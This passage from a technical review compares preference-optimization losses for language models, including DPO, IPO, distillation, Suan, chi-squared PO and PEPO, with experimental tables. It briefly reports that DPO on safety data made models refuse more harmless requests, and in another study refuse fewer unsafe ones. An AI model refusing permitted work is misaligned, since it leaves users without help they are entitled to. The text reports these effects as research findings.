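This fraction keeps rising as the rejected response becomes less likely relative to the chosen one, so it has no finite maximum. A second term raises the log-probability of the answers from the earlier fine-tuning. MPO still leaves the margin on the preference pairs unbounded, yet it lost only one point on MATH and gained on the other two tests.

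The comparison with IPO somewhat favours MPO, because MPO's second term adds training on HellaSwag and mathematics problems, which would raise those scores whatever the preference loss did. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating the fine-tuning data can cause overfitting. The extra training doesn't affect the comparison between DPO and IPO, which shows that a finite target was not enough to protect unrelated skills.

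A more recent comparison found a clearer benefit from IPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight open families on a dataset of safety preferences. After DPO, the models gave far fewer unsafe answers to harmful prompts, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave less useful answers. IPO mostly avoided these side effects but reduced unsafe answers only slightly.

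Both results would make sense if IPO had moved the models less. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran each older method with the default settings from its original paper, and the same β leads to very different distances from the reference model in DPO and IPO. To separate the effect of a finite target from that of a smaller change, someone would have to compare the two methods at the same distance.

### Reward distillation with biased labels

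Fisch and colleagues designed an experiment with misleading labels. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could later score the trained models with the same oracle. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. At 20%, a model could learn to write short summaries and score badly with the oracle.

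The models trained for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, just over five epochs, and the researchers used a validation set to choose checkpoints and settings. Every method improved on the fine-tuned model at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, plain distillation did best and was again significantly better than DPO and IPO.

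IPO and distillation both bound the margin, so the bound alone cannot explain why distillation did better. The targets probably matter more. The reward model learned from the same biased pairs, but it gives a small score difference when two responses seem close in quality, and it can even prefer the rejected response when the label conflicts with the rest of the data. IPO pushes every pair toward the same margin in the direction of its label.

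When the preference data mostly favoured short summaries, the best results came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias. In each batch, the language model trained towards whichever reward model it already matched most closely. On individual examples, the closest match was often a reward model with the opposite bias to the training data. The researchers knew which bias they had introduced and built the ensemble to counter it. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training brought no gain.

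On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where the researchers introduced no bias, the advantage of a finite target over DPO's infinite one nearly disappeared once they had tuned both methods. Plain distillation won 48.2% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. The ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

### Anchoring the probabilities themselves

A margin target can't stop both responses in a pair from becoming less likely. The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term, a small multiple of -log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. This term is lowest when the model always writes the chosen response. If a prompt has only one chosen response, both parts of the loss keep falling as the chosen response's probability approaches one and the rejected response's approaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the total. Adding the term therefore tests the opposite change from IPO, because it supports the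 chosen response's probability without limiting the margin.

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained models with and without this term. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each mathematics problem during training, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 43.5% with DPO alone and 45.7% with the likelihood term added. Training only on the correct answers, without comparing them to incorrect ones, gave 43.1%, so the improvement came from combining DPO with the likelihood term.

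The likelihood term also improved all four losses that compare whole groups of correct and incorrect answers, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. Without it, several runs improved at first and then collapsed. The reported accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the difference at the end of training. On a fixed set of responses, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell substantially under all four losses without the term, and adding it prevented most of that fall.

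The benefit may depend on the task, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a similar term did not prevent DPO's decline on Reddit summaries.

Fisch and colleagues add a different anchor, a penalty of γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses from the reference model, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over responses from the trained model. It goes to infinity if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the reference model could write. To find the resting point, they approximate the penalty using only the responses in the preference pairs and hold the chosen response's probability fixed. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability by a small amount then reduces the DPO loss at a rate of βσ(-m) but raises the penalty at a rate of γ. The two balance when

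σ(-m) = γ/β, or m = log(β/γ - 1)

At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the margin rests at 2.2, the same value as with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. In the summarisation experiment, this penalised DPO did not outperform the distillation methods. The researchers raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, so at β = 0.1 the resting margin would have started at 6.9. The penalty may have been too weak for most of the run to make much difference.

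Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, anchors each of the two responses separately. Write d for the current log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and u_w and u_l for how much each log-probability has changed since the reference model. The loss is

log(1 + e^(-(d + τ))) + λ [log cosh(u_w/2) + log cosh(u_l/2)]

Here τ and λ are positive constants. The first term always falls as d rises, but its slope shrinks. The slope of the second term, the anchor, approaches λ/2 as a response moves away from its starting probability, so the anchor eventually outweighs the preference term. If the two log-probabilities can change independently, they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. For example, if τ = λ = 1 and the rejected response starts out e^10 times as likely as the chosen one, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has gained 4.5 units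 of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 4.5. A loss that depends only on the gap would be equally low if the chosen response had lost 20 units and the rejected one 29.

When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2, DPO made the chosen responses much less likely, but Suan did not. Across the eight families, Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals or loss of quality, and it made the models safer than IPO did. These results are encouraging evidence for anchoring individual probabilities, but the researchers tuned Suan's settings and left the other methods at their defaults.

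χ²-regularisation restrains large increases in probability instead. Let z be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. In χ²PO (the method that appeared earlier as χPO), it is β(z + log z). At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 requires z to be about 22,000 in DPO but only about 8 in χ²PO. The log term still allows the rejected response's probability to fall without limit, so χ²PO also caps the margin.

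The extra penalty works best if the reference model resembles the source of the data. Barla and colleagues show this with three responses, the best of which makes up 93% of the data. χ²PO did better than DPO when the reference model gave the responses the same proportions as the data. With a reference model that gave 99.95% of its probability to a worse response, χ²PO failed to choose the best one, because raising its probability from almost zero carried a huge penalty.

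### PEPO's ensemble and its guarantee

PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, does not need a reference model that resembles the data. It gives each answer the lowest probability that any model in the ensemble assigns, then rescales the results to add up to one. An answer that only one model overrates therefore has little influence. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 40% and another gives it 1%, while both give answer B 20%. PEPO uses 1% for A and 20% for B before rescaling, so it would produce B 20 times as often as A.

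Barla and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 - δ, PEPO falls short of any comparison model on the RLHF objective by at most roughly

√(C × e^R × X × A² × log(1/δ) / N)

N is the number of preference pairs, R the largest possible reward, X the number of prompts and A the number of possible responses. C measures how poorly the data covers what the comparison model would write. If that model always gives an answer that makes up 5% of the data, C is 20. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on whichever model the data covers worst. If that model always gives an answer found once in a million responses, C is a million.

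The guarantee helps explain why agreement is useful, but it does not cover language models in practice. It depends on the square of A, the number of possible responses, which is far larger for a language model than any dataset could match. The theorem also requires about 3.5 × log(XA²/δ) models in the ensemble. That is 32 models for one prompt, 20 responses and 95% confidence, whereas Barla and colleagues got the best results in a test of this size with three.

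Their language-model experiments used two to four models and trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a range of other systems. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates against the initial model, at each method's best epoch, were:

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard error, which was at most 1.6 points for any score. The likelihood term had a weight of only 0.005, compared with 1 in the experiments of Leng and colleagues, so the last column tests that remedy only weakly.

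PEPO's win rate held steady over several epochs while DPO's dropped, even though the loss for each model in PEPO's ensemble still had no finite minimum. This result bears on what causes DPO's decline. PEPO takes more compute to run than DPO because every model in the ensemble has to score each token. An exact version that accepts or rejects whole responses took about 80 hours to evaluate on one GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version.

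### Changing β or the reference model during training

Some methods adjust β during training or from pair to pair. Like any other choice of β, this affects the speed of training but does not create a stopping point. The schedule of Qu and colleagues even lets the log-ratio gap grow further.

Updating the reference model doesn't create a stopping point either. *TPMM-DPO* describes two earlier methods that do this. TR-DPO either blends the current model into the reference or periodically replaces the reference with it, while sDPO splits the dataset into parts and uses the model trained on each part as the reference for the next.

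Replacing the reference resets every margin to zero. A pair that had reached a margin of 3, with a gradient weight of 0.047, returns to a weight of 0.5. If training brings its margin back to 3 at β = 0.1, its total gap from the original model is 60 instead of 30. These methods may help, for example by keeping the gradient from concentrating on a few mislabelled pairs, but they make it easier for the model to move away from the original model.

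### Fresh pairs from the current model

DPO normally trains on responses collected beforehand, so the data contain no preference labels for the new responses a model starts to write during training. Sampling new pairs from the current model and labelling them provides these. In the two-token example, DPO on "aab" over "abb" eventually moved most of the probability to "aaa". That model would often write "aaa", and a judge who prefers "aab" would reject it. Adding the pair "aab" over "aaa" gives the loss a finite minimum, because the two pairs push the probability of "a" in opposite directions. With equal weight on both pairs, the minimum is at even odds. When a model's responses share parameters, new data can therefore create a stopping point without any change to the loss function.

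Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this kind of training with Llama-3.2-3B over three rounds. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, a reward model chose between them, and the current model became the reference for the next round. They also reversed a share of the labels at random. The table gives the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model:

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
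|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The model improved in every round with correct labels, but got worse in the third when 10% of the labels were reversed. That 1.8-point drop is about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from UltraFeedback the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance. The DPO loss had no target margin in any of these runs, so the difference came from the labels, and fresh responses help only if they are labelled well.

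Fu and Xue's own method uses a weighted average of the models from all previous rounds as the reference. With 10% of the labels reversed, it reached 68.4% in the third round, which suggests that replacing the reference with the latest model was part of the problem. Robust DPO reached 65.9% at the same noise level, compared with a best of 61.5% for repeated DPO, even though its loss pushes margins up harder than DPO's.

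These results lack a control trained for three rounds on the original pairs, so they do not show how much fresh sampling contributed. Sampling from the model once, before training, is not a reliable safeguard. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models generated both responses in every pair, and DPO still made them refuse fewer unsafe requests.

### Why limiting the gap is not enough

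A finite target still fixes only the ratio between two probabilities, as in the example from Asadi and colleagues. The appendix to the preprint by Azar and colleagues gives a case with three responses, where the data compare only the first two. If everyone prefers the first, the IPO loss at β = 1 is zero both when the probabilities are 62%, 38% and 0% and when they are 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%.

A loss can safely depend only on a difference if the training pairs include every possible pair of responses. Fisch and colleagues prove that reward distillation then has the same solution as RLHF with the same reward model. All the differences are fixed, and because probabilities must add up to one, only one model fits them. Real preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the probabilities of the others depend on how the model generalises.

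A finite target fixes the problem that Azar and colleagues set out to solve. With such a target, β again controls how far a pair's odds move, and a single label, right or wrong, can't drive a response's probability to zero. These benefits should matter most in long runs at moderate or large β, where a model has time to reach the target. At small β, quality can decline before the model reaches it.

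The remaining damage has other causes. IPO lost mathematical ability in a single epoch and, in other experiments, moved probability to unseen or opposite answers. PEPO and MPO do not bound the margin on the preference pairs, yet PEPO kept its win rate steady and MPO preserved most of the skills that IPO lost. The unbounded margin therefore explains why DPO training never converges, but only part of why the model gets worse.
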